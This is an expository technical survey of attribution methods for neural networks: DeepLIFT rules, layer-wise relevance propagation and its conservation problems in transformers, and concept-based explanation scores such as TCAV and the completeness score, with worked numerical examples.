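The multiplier $m(x \to t) = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$ is the contribution per unit of change. It resembles a slope, but it covers the whole distance from the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers across layers with a chain rule. If the inputs $x_i$ feed neurons $y_j$, which feed $z$, then

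$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\, m(y_j \to z).$$

The chain rule preserves the total. Multiplying its right side by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over $i$ gives $\sum_j m(y_j \to z)\, \Delta y_j$, because the contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$. This sum equals $\Delta z$.

Each kind of layer needs its own multipliers. In a linear layer they are the weights, and the bias, a constant that the layer adds, cancels out of the difference. For a function with one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule uses $\Delta y / \Delta x$. Here is the rule at work on $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$:

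| Step | At $x = 0$ | At $x = 2$ | Difference | Multiplier from the step before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| $u = 1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| $f = 1 - v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the multipliers is 1/2, and $x$ changed by 2, so the contribution of $x$ is 1. This equals the whole rise in the output and matches the value from integrated gradients.

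Using differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until $x$ exceeds 10. Just below 10, multiplying the gradient by the input assigns zero to both $x$ and the bias, but at $x = 10.01$ it assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. The Rescale rule assigns 0.01 to $x$ at that point.

The Rescale rule can miss an input's effect when inputs cancel inside a neuron. For example, a network can compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, the ReLU outputs 0 at both points, so its multiplier is 0 and the contributions are $(1, 0)$. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative changes entering a neuron and averages each one's effect over the two possible orders. In this example, $x_1$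 adds 1 to the ReLU's input and $x_2$ subtracts 3. The +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so it gets $1/2$. By the same averaging, the −3 gets $-1/2$. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, so $x_1$ contributes $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ and $x_2$ contributes $0 - (-1/2) = 1/2$, which are the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel chose more effective pixels than the other backpropagation methods they tried. In a network that detects two patterns in simulated DNA, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients sometimes gave no credit to one pattern when both were necessary, and RevealCancel fixed this. However, RevealCancel can give credit to noise that never gets a neuron past its threshold, so for DNA they preferred Rescale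 in the early layers. Both rules satisfy summation-to-delta, so that property can't be used to choose between them.

Summation-to-delta can make scores harder to compare. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, and an input of 0 gives 0.5. Suppose a sigmoid is applied to $x_1 + x_2$, and both have a reference value of 0. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, $x_1$ gets a score of nearly 0.5. If both are 100, each gets about 0.25, although both are larger than before. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by computing scores for the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

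### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 to score the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. It passes back the output itself, and the amount that a neuron receives is called its relevance. Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the bias. The basic rule returns its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

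$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The stabilizer $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Without biases or a stabilizer, the fractions for each $j$ add up to 1, which gives the conservation equation:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = f(x).$$

A function with one input, such as ReLU, passes on everything it receives.

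A layer with two inputs and two neurons shows where relevance can be lost. The first neuron has activation 10, of which 6 comes from input 1, 2 from input 2 and 2 from its bias. The second has activation 0.1, made up of 2 from input 1 and −1.9 from input 2. The neurons receive relevance 10 and 1, respectively.

| Where the relevance goes | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
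| Input 1 | 26 | 15.94 |
| Input 2 | −17 | −7.52 |
| Bias | 2 | 1.98 |
| Stabilizer | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Stabilizers are useful for neurons like the second, whose contributions almost cancel. Without a stabilizer, a relevance of 1 becomes shares of 20 and −19. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares are 10 and −9.5, and the stabilizer absorbs half of the neuron's relevance, compared with only 1% of the first neuron's. In practice $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, often around $10^{-6}$, so stabilizers usually absorb very little.

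Biases can absorb a lot of the relevance. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain that the 2015 method treats each bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, so the relevance it receives counts as preserved. They mention that all the relevance can instead be returned to the inputs, either by spreading the bias's share equally among them or by leaving the bias out of the division.

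The extra-neuron convention can make conservation nearly uninformative. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole output comes from the final bias, so the bias receives all of the relevance and $x$ receives none. The relevance still sums to the output, but the explanation has the same defect as the plain gradient, which is also zero here. This happens because the original rules without stabilizers are equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying the gradient by the input, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

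Many other rules also conserve the total. The $\gamma$-rule multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing up the relevance, which makes image maps less noisy. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the second neuron above passes back about 4.17 and −3.17 instead of 20 and −19, and both pairs add up to 1.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods can explain the same function in two different ways. The ordinary chain rule gives the same gradient however a network arranges its intermediate steps. Ratios of finite differences don't have this property when a neuron has several inputs, so the result can depend on the arrangement. Their counterexample uses two networks:

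$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner expressions differ only when $x_1 < 1$, where both networks output 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At $(3, 1)$ both output 1, and at the reference $(0, 0)$ both output 0. In $f$, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output rises by 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1/2 and the contributions are $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the input of the ReLU around $x_1 - 1$ rises by 3 and its output rises by 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the contributions are $(2, -1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks.

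Relevance propagation gives the same two conflicting answers if it leaves biases out of the division. If the biases keep their shares, it assigns $(3, -1)$ to the inputs of both networks and the remaining −1 to a bias. In this example, forcing the whole total onto the inputs therefore makes the answer depend on the implementation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with products. One common rule splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24. Computing $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. The researchers then built two image classifiers with identical weights that multiplied the same matrices in a different order. Their outputs were identical, but the correlation between their attributions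 was only 0.79.

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation of a mechanism should depend on the mechanism. Two programs may sort a list by different procedures, and explanations of how they work should differ even though the sorted lists are the same. This is a good reply when the aim is to understand or change a particular network, because knowing only the function it computes is not enough for that. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, used relevance to find the neurons behind a language model's answer that ice bears live in the "Arctic". They changed the answer to "Desert" by disabling the neuron for "Arctic" and activating a different one.

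The reply is weaker for attributions to inputs. Someone refused a loan has little reason to care how the bank's software groups its multiplications, and $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ and $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ hardly count as different mechanisms. One compromise is to rewrite every network in a standard form before explaining it. Researchers already do this for batch normalization, a rescaling step they merge into the preceding layer. You and colleagues suggest treating larger blocks of attention in a similar way, but they don't offer a working rule.

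### Why transformers lose the total

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, and two of their components break conservation when the backward pass uses the gradient times the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the size of the discrepancy for each component.

The first component is attention. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector $x_i$. Attention outputs weighted averages $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores for how well tokens match into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens therefore influence the output twice, through the vectors and through the weights. The same happens in a simple product $ab$, where the gradient times the input gives $ab$ to each factor and so $2ab$ in total. For attention,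 under a simplifying assumption that the scores and vectors average to zero, the surplus is

$$2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $q_{:j}$ are the matching scores. Since the scores are computed from the tokens, this covariance is rarely zero.

Layer normalization does more damage. It subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ added to the variance. Doubling all the activations barely changes the result, so the gradient times the input adds up to almost nothing:

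$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, only 1% of the total survives one such layer.

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention and normalization linear, so the proportional rule applies. In their experiments, the scores then added up much more closely to the output, with mild deviations that they think come from biases. With the unmodified gradient method, the sums for a transformer that classifies digits had been almost anticorrelated with the output.

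The price is that the attention weights get no credit, so the explanation leaves out how the model chose which tokens to attend to. Achtibat and colleagues object to this. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weights and the token vectors, then sends the weights' half back through the softmax:

$$R_i^{(l-1)} = x_i \Big( R_i^{(l)} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{(l)} \Big),$$

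where $x_i$ are the softmax's inputs and $s_i$ its outputs. This rule isn't conservative. If all the inputs are 0, for example, it passes nothing back. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that the softmax of $N$ zeros is $1/N$ for each input, so the function behaves as if it had a built-in bias, and a bias may absorb relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule by simply multiplying the gradient by the input, so at this step AttnLRP keeps the ordinary gradient.

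The defense is reasonable as bookkeeping, but the amounts of missing relevance are large. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on image transformers. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constants kept 0.82.

### Position and image structure

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, identified another place where relevance is lost. Transformers need information about the order of their tokens, and many add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Earlier rules kept only the token's share of the relevance and dropped the position's share. In three sizes of the image transformer DeiT, position accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance. Dropping the position's share can make an explanation useless. Bakish and colleagues construct a small model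 whose prediction depends only on position, and the older rules give every token a score of zero.

Their fix treats each input as a token paired with its position and propagates relevance to both. They prove that this conserves the total if the other rules do. However, their final map adds up only the positive scores for each token, so the numbers a user sees needn't sum to the output.

Many image transformers also merge neighboring patches or restrict attention to small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for these operations. Nishankar and colleagues reduce them to four types: linear maps, products of two activations, normalizations, and rearrangements of values. Each type has a rule that conserves relevance apart from biases and stabilizers, and chaining these rules also conserves it. In a reference implementation of the individual operations, conservation held almost to the limits of computer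 arithmetic.

On pretrained models, much less of the total reached the pixels. The table shows the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the output, where 1 is exact. It also shows how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object, over 100 images per model.

| Model | AttnLRP without new rules: sum | AttnLRP: hits | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
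| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Nishankar and colleagues call their method conservation-valid, but they claim exactness only for the tokens inside the network. At the pixels, between 23% and 87% of the output is missing, which they attribute to the $\gamma$-rule in the layers closest to the image. The pixel scores are an improvement over scores that sum to zero, but an insurer couldn't use them to account for a premium.

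### Did restoring the total make explanations more faithful?

This isn't guaranteed, because many faithfulness tests remove features in order of their scores and measure how the prediction changes. Multiplying every score by the same positive number can correct the total without changing the order, so it doesn't affect these tests. New propagation rules can improve the test results only by changing the features' relative scores.

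The rules of Ali and colleagues improved the attributions. To test this, they started from an empty input, added the highest-scoring parts first and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2 film reviews, the area under this curve went from 0.847 with gradient times input to 0.908 with both rules, and the combination scored best on all nine datasets. Most of the gain came from the layer normalization rule, which reached 0.907 alone, compared with 0.855 for the attention rule alone. This fits the theory, because the normalization layers had lost the most relevance.

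Later comparisons are more mixed. You et al. compared attributions with the effect of removing one word at a time, after rescaling every attribution to the same total. On SST reviews, treating attention weights as constants gave a correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer IMDB reviews the two were nearly tied at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients, which is complete by construction, had correlations of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. In tests that removed words cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better than the constant-attention method on SST and slightly worse on IMDB. Removing single words is an imperfect standard, since it assigns the full 24 to each factor of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and can produce unnatural text. Still, completeness clearly didn't help integrated gradients here.

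Adding position improved results in most of Bakish and colleagues' tests, though often only slightly. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMA 3, the area under the curve rose from 0.559 to 0.562. When they removed the most relevant image patches first, their method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Scores for position alone, which ignore the tokens' share of the total, came close to AttnLRP on most language tests and sometimes beat the combined method.

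Nishankar and colleagues found that a popular faithfulness measure couldn't distinguish between the methods on image transformers, because covering important regions barely changed these models' predictions. They instead used Shapley values for groups of pixels as the reference. On EfficientViT-B2, their attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the Shapley values, compared with 0.28 for integrated gradients. On the standard image transformer ViT-B, however, AttnLRP's softmax rule located objects better than theirs, though with more than twice the conservation error.

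The table above gives the strongest practical reason to check the total. Four of the AttnLRP maps summed to zero and still pointed to the right object in 80% to 93% of images, so a user who looked only at where the maps pointed could not have told that the propagation had failed.

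## Concepts that suffice to recover the prediction: the completeness score

Even when pixel scores add up exactly, the user may still have to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common. Concept-based methods start from the shared property, such as stripes, and measure how it relates to the prediction. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). With TCAV, an analyst can define a concept after the model is trained by supplying a set of examples.

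TCAV computes the concept vector $c$ from this set. It then takes every example of a class $k$ and checks whether a tiny step from its activations in the direction $c$ would raise the score of class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of examples for which it would:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(\Phi(x)) \cdot c > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$ and $h_k$ is the prediction head's score for that class. If a step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Analysts compute the same score for vectors built from random images, and they call a concept related to the class only if its score differs significantly from the random ones.

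A 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues describes a test of whether such scores help people. TCAV's creators trained classifiers on captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a taxi with the word "cab" at the bottom. Some classifiers relied on the object and others on the caption, and fifty participants had to tell which one a model used. With saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would give. With TCAV scores, the review reports, participants almost always answered correctly.

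*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) removed the need for hand-picked examples. Its method, ACE, cuts the images of a class into segments, groups similar segments into concepts and ranks the concepts by TCAV score. Researchers still use TCAV and ACE. *FastCAV* (2025) computes concept vectors faster and finds that both methods give similar explanations with these vectors as with the standard ones.

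### Important concepts can leave a prediction unexplained

When Yeh and colleagues proposed the completeness score in 2019, their main objection to TCAV and ACE was that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from enough to predict the model's output. The TCAV score also measures how often a concept raises the class score but not by how much, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score of every zebra image scores 1. And if people choose the concepts, they may test only the ones they already suspect.

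Yeh and colleagues also object that TCAV can miss concepts that matter only in combination, because it relies on slopes. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a function called exclusive or (XOR). One smooth version is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, whose slope in $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. This slope is 1 at $(1, 0)$ and −1 at $(0, 1)$, the two inputs in class 1, so the first concept's TCAV score is one half. Almost any random direction also scores one half, because the gradients at the two inputs are exact opposites. A comparison with random directions would therefore find neither concept significant, although together they determine the output.

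Yeh and colleagues propose testing a whole set of concepts at once by checking whether the concept scores are a sufficient statistic for the model's output.

### From activations to concept scores

The activations at a chosen layer consist of $T$ parts with $d$ numbers each. In an image network, each part corresponds to a patch of the picture. Yeh and colleagues scale each part's activations $\phi(x_t)$ to length 1, and the concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ also have length 1. They take the inner product of each part with every concept vector and replace values below a threshold $\beta$ with 0. They reason that a low inner product means only that the part lacks the concept, so differences among low values are meaningless. They then divide the $m$ numbers for each part by the length of the vector they form.

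Suppose a patch has inner products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 with three concept vectors, and the threshold is 0.2. Trimming gives the vector $(0.3, 0, 0.4)$. Dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the concept scores $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$.

The division is for numerical stability, but it also discards how strongly a patch matches the concepts. A patch with inner products of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 matches the concepts twice as strongly but gets the same scores. With only one concept, every score is either 0 or 1. The 2022 review defines the concept scores as plain inner products, with no threshold or division, so two papers that cite the same completeness score may compute it from different concept scores.

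### Recovering the prediction

The concept scores for all parts form a list $v(x)$ of $T \cdot m$ numbers. A function $g$ turns this list back into activations, and the model's own prediction head $h$ turns those activations into a prediction. In the VGG-16 layer with 49 patches of 512 numbers each, ten concepts would give 490 scores, from which $g$ has to produce 25,088 activations. These can differ from the original activations as long as the head predicts the right class from them.

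The best $g$ isn't known in advance, so Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $g$ and keep the head fixed. They give two reasons for keeping the head instead of training a new classifier directly on the concept scores: the completeness score then depends on the architecture and parameters of the model they want to explain, and training $g$ alone takes much less computation.

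The concept completeness score compares the accuracy of this patched model with the accuracy of the original:

$$\eta(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of $x$, the probabilities are accuracies on validation data, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $\sup_g$ denotes the best accuracy any $g$ can reach. Training may not find the best $g$, so a computed score can be too low.

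Suppose a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative is right 90% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time. If the best $g$ reaches an accuracy of 0.89 from the concept scores, then

$$\eta = \frac{0.89 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = \frac{0.39}{0.40} = 0.975.$$

The score subtracts the accuracy of guessing so that concepts that carry no information get a score of 0. Without the subtraction, they would score $0.50/0.90$, or about 0.56, because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 0.50.

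### One missing concept can cost the whole score

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for the score with a longer version of the XOR model. The input consists of $m$ independent features, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each feature is a concept. With all $m$ concepts, the output is certain, so the score is 1. If one concept is missing, the others don't help predict the output, because the missing feature is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The best possible accuracy is 0.5, so the score is 0.

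The example supports the case against ranking concepts one by one, since any ranking that left out a single concept would be useless. It also shows that the score can be a poor guide when searching for concepts, because an analyst who had found 19 of 20 would get a score of 0, the same as an analyst who had found none.

For less extreme models, the 2022 review suggests that the analyst should look for more concepts if a hand-labeled set scores too low. Yeh and colleagues also suggest that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the model bases its decisions on something hard to explain.

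### True labels, and scores above 1

The formula compares predictions with the true labels, not with the original model's outputs, so the patched model can get a perfect score without always agreeing with the original. If both models are right on 90% of reviews but make their mistakes on different ones, the completeness score is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the reviews.

The score can exceed 1, because the definition allows $g$ to make better use of the concept scores than the model did. If the patched model reached an accuracy of 0.92 in the review example, the score would be $0.42/0.40 = 1.05$. This would mean that the concepts are good for the task, but the score would no longer be a share of the model's accuracy.

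True labels make sense for testing whether the concepts are sufficient for the task, but they are the wrong standard for explaining a particular model, because its mistakes also need explaining. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, illustrate this with a loan decision. Someone who wants to know how an applicant's profession affected the decision does not need to know whether the applicant later repaid. They therefore replace $y$ with the model's own prediction. The original model then has an accuracy of 1 by definition, so no set of concepts can score above 1.

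Kůr and colleagues compare outputs instead of predicted classes. Their model completeness error is the smallest root-mean-square difference between the model's outputs and those of any function of the concept scores. This catches differences that accuracy ignores, such as a patched model that picks the right class with 55% confidence where the original had 99%. They also drop the fixed head, to separate the information in the concepts from the performance of a particular map. In their tests on an image network, this made little practical difference, as newly trained heads reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with running the original head on activations rebuilt from the concepts.

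### Searching for a complete set

The score can evaluate any set of concepts, but Yeh and colleagues also use it to find new ones. They train the concept vectors and $g$ together, and the model itself stays frozen. The objective, summed over the training examples, is

$$\max_{c_1, \dots, c_m,\, g} \; \log h_y\big(g(v(x))\big) + R(c).$$

The first term is large when the patched model assigns a high probability to the correct label. It replaces accuracy, which changes in jumps and so gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. The term $R(c)$ is the second objective, which keeps the concepts understandable:

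$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{p \in N_k} \phi(p) \cdot c_k \;-\; \lambda_2 \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k.$$

Here $N_k$ contains the $K$ training patches closest to concept $k$, so the first sum rewards close matches and the second penalizes near-duplicate concepts. Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average number of examples per class. They advise choosing the largest weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that keep the completeness score high, usually above 0.95.

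Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, would be a simpler way to summarize activations. Yeh and colleagues prove that it maximizes a quantity closely related to the completeness score, but only under conditions they call extremely stringent, including that the prediction head preserves distances. Real heads can turn a small error in the activations into a large change in the output, so the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that matter for the prediction.

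### ConceptSHAP

A complete set may contain concepts of very different importance. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley's rule. Each concept's share is the average increase in $\eta$ from adding it to the concepts before it, taken over all orderings of the concepts.

In the XOR model, a concept adds to the completeness score only when it joins last, so each of the $m$ concepts gets a share of $1/m$. This fixes the problem with TCAV, which couldn't tell these concepts from random directions.

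ConceptSHAP is additively complete, but it divides the completeness score, which is a property of the model over a whole dataset. As Kůr and colleagues point out, it doesn't break down the output for an individual input. A share of 0.5 means that the concept accounts for half of the above-chance accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the concept raised or lowered the score of a particular review. Yeh and colleagues also define a version for single classes, which measures accuracy only on examples of that class. A concept's overall share is the average of its class shares, weighted by class size.

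The exact calculation needs a completeness score for every subset of the concepts. For 53 concepts that is about $9 \times 10^{15}$ subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares with the regression from Kernel SHAP.

### What the experiments found

Yeh and colleagues first tested the search on artificial images for which they knew the right answer. Each of 15 kinds of shape appeared in an image with a probability of one half, in a random color and position. The network had to predict 15 labels, all of which depended only on the first five shapes. Some labels were simple, such as "shape 3 is present", and others were combinations, such as "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present".

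They compared their search with ACE, PCA and k-means clustering, which groups similar patches and uses the center of each group as a concept. Each method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students then saw the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges.

| Method | Correct shapes found, out of 5 | Answers matching the majority, out of 5 | Automated match with the true shapes |
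| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not measured |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The students agreed almost as often about the rival methods' concepts as about the new method's, so most of the rivals' concepts were clear enough. But they were often the wrong ones, because some methods found the same shape twice and others found shapes that had no effect on the labels. Optimizing for completeness targets both errors, so this is good evidence that it helps. The comparison does favor the new method, since PCA and k-means aren't given the correct labels. Only eight students judged each method, but the automated measure of how well the concept vectors detect the five shapes also ranks the new method first.

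The next test used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and a network with an accuracy of 0.9. The search started with 70 concepts, and 53 remained after near-duplicates were removed. These 53 had a higher completeness score than the concepts from rival methods, and a much higher score than concepts from the same search without the completeness term. Yeh and colleagues report that the score stays above 0.9 for a wide range of weights in $R(c)$. With 50 classes, guessing is right about 2% of the time, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.81, nine points below the network's.

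Many of the 53 concepts apply to several animals. One shows an oval head with large black eyes and matters for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another shows grass and matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which often appear on grassland in the photographs. Such a concept could alert a developer that the network may be recognizing the background instead of the animal. But grass would help to recover the labels even if the network ignored it, because any concept that correlates with the right answer raises the score.

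The last test used IMDB film reviews and a network that classifies them as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97. One covered harsh criticism, and another covered milder complaints, with frequent words such as "not" and "too". A third mostly concerned the plot and leaned positive, and the fourth covered strong praise, with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful". Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 before the addition.

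| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding its phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder complaints | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Plot, mostly positive | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The phrases moved the predictions in the expected directions. Yeh and colleagues take this as support for the concepts, but it is weak support, since adding "awful" to a review should lower the output of any sentiment classifier, whatever concepts it uses. The first two rows of the table are more interesting. Harsh criticism moved the prediction much further, but milder complaints got the larger ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the concept for milder complaints identifies weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses. If so, a concept can contribute a lot to accuracy by settling difficult cases, even if it has little effect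 on a typical review.

The four ConceptSHAP values sum to 0.901, although they should sum to the completeness score of 0.97. The appendix attributes the values to the Kernel SHAP regression, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. That regression normally preserves the total, so it may have used a different value for the full set of concepts, or a value above 0 for the empty set. The four values are best treated as estimates.

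A score of 0.97 from four concepts may also be less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two classes. A single concept, "favorable review", could probably recover most of the predictions and so be nearly complete, yet it would explain almost nothing.

### A version without a learned map

Feng and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the score doesn't require any training. They consider a single concept that is either present or absent, a model with two possible outputs, −1 and +1, and the model's own predictions in place of the true labels. The best use of the concept is then to split the inputs into those with it and those without it, and to guess the more common prediction in each group. If the predictions in a group average $\mu$, this guess is right with probability $(1 + |\mu|)/2$. Combining the two groups gives the accuracy term in the numerator of the completeness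 score:

$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell \in \{-1, 1\}} \big|\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if the input has the concept and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 photographs shows a zebra. Of 200 photographs with stripes, it calls 180 zebras. Of 800 without stripes, it calls 40 zebras. The average predictions are 0.8 and −0.9, so

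$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8) = 0.94.$$

Counting gives the same result, because the guess is right for 180 striped and 760 unstriped photographs. If random guessing is right half the time, the completeness score is $(0.94 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.88$.

In this example, the completeness score also depends on the value chosen for $a_r$. The model answers "no zebra" for 780 of the 1,000 photographs, so always guessing "no zebra", without using any concepts, is right 78% of the time. If $a_r$ is 0.5, a useless concept gets a score of 0.56. If $a_r$ is 0.78, it scores 0 and stripes score $0.16/0.22$, or about 0.73. Yeh and colleagues define $a_r$ only as the accuracy of random prediction, so anyone who reports a score for unbalanced classes should state which value they used.

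The formula needs neither a learned map nor access to the model's activations, but it does need to know which inputs have the concept. Feng and colleagues use human labels and show that an image-captioning model can supply many of them. The original score depends on whether the network's activations contain the concept, whereas this one depends on whether the concept's presence in the photograph is associated with the prediction.

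The shortcut also works best for one concept at a time. The same argument would cover several concepts if each combination of present and absent concepts formed its own group, but ten concepts give 1,024 groups, and 53 give far more groups than there are photographs. Larger sets of concepts still need a trained map that can generalize across combinations.

Feng and colleagues also use their framework to interpret the older methods. They read the completeness score as a measure of sufficiency, or how well the concept predicts the model's answer. They read TCAV as a measure of necessity, or how common the concept is among inputs that the model assigns to the class. In the zebra example, the model answers "zebra" for 180 of the 200 striped photographs (sufficiency), and 180 of the 220 photographs with that answer have stripes (necessity).

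The link between TCAV and necessity depends on strong conditions. It applies to the last layer and to a version of TCAV that averages the slopes instead of counting the positive ones. The theorem also requires the classifier to give a positive prediction only when the activations point almost exactly in the direction of its weights. To guarantee that the two measures differ by less than 0.1, the angle between the activations and the weights must be under about 3 degrees. Few real classifiers meet this condition, so the link is better understood as an analogy.

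### How researchers use the score now

Most later work uses the score to compare sets of concepts produced by other methods. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces a trained network with several simple models, each of which handles some of the inputs and makes predictions that can be written as logical rules about concepts. To check whether the concepts in the rules are sufficient, the paper reports the completeness score of the most important ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, the top ten concepts scored 0.9, compared with 0.75 for a method that uses a single simple model for all birds. The original network's accuracy was 92%, so these scores correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 69%.

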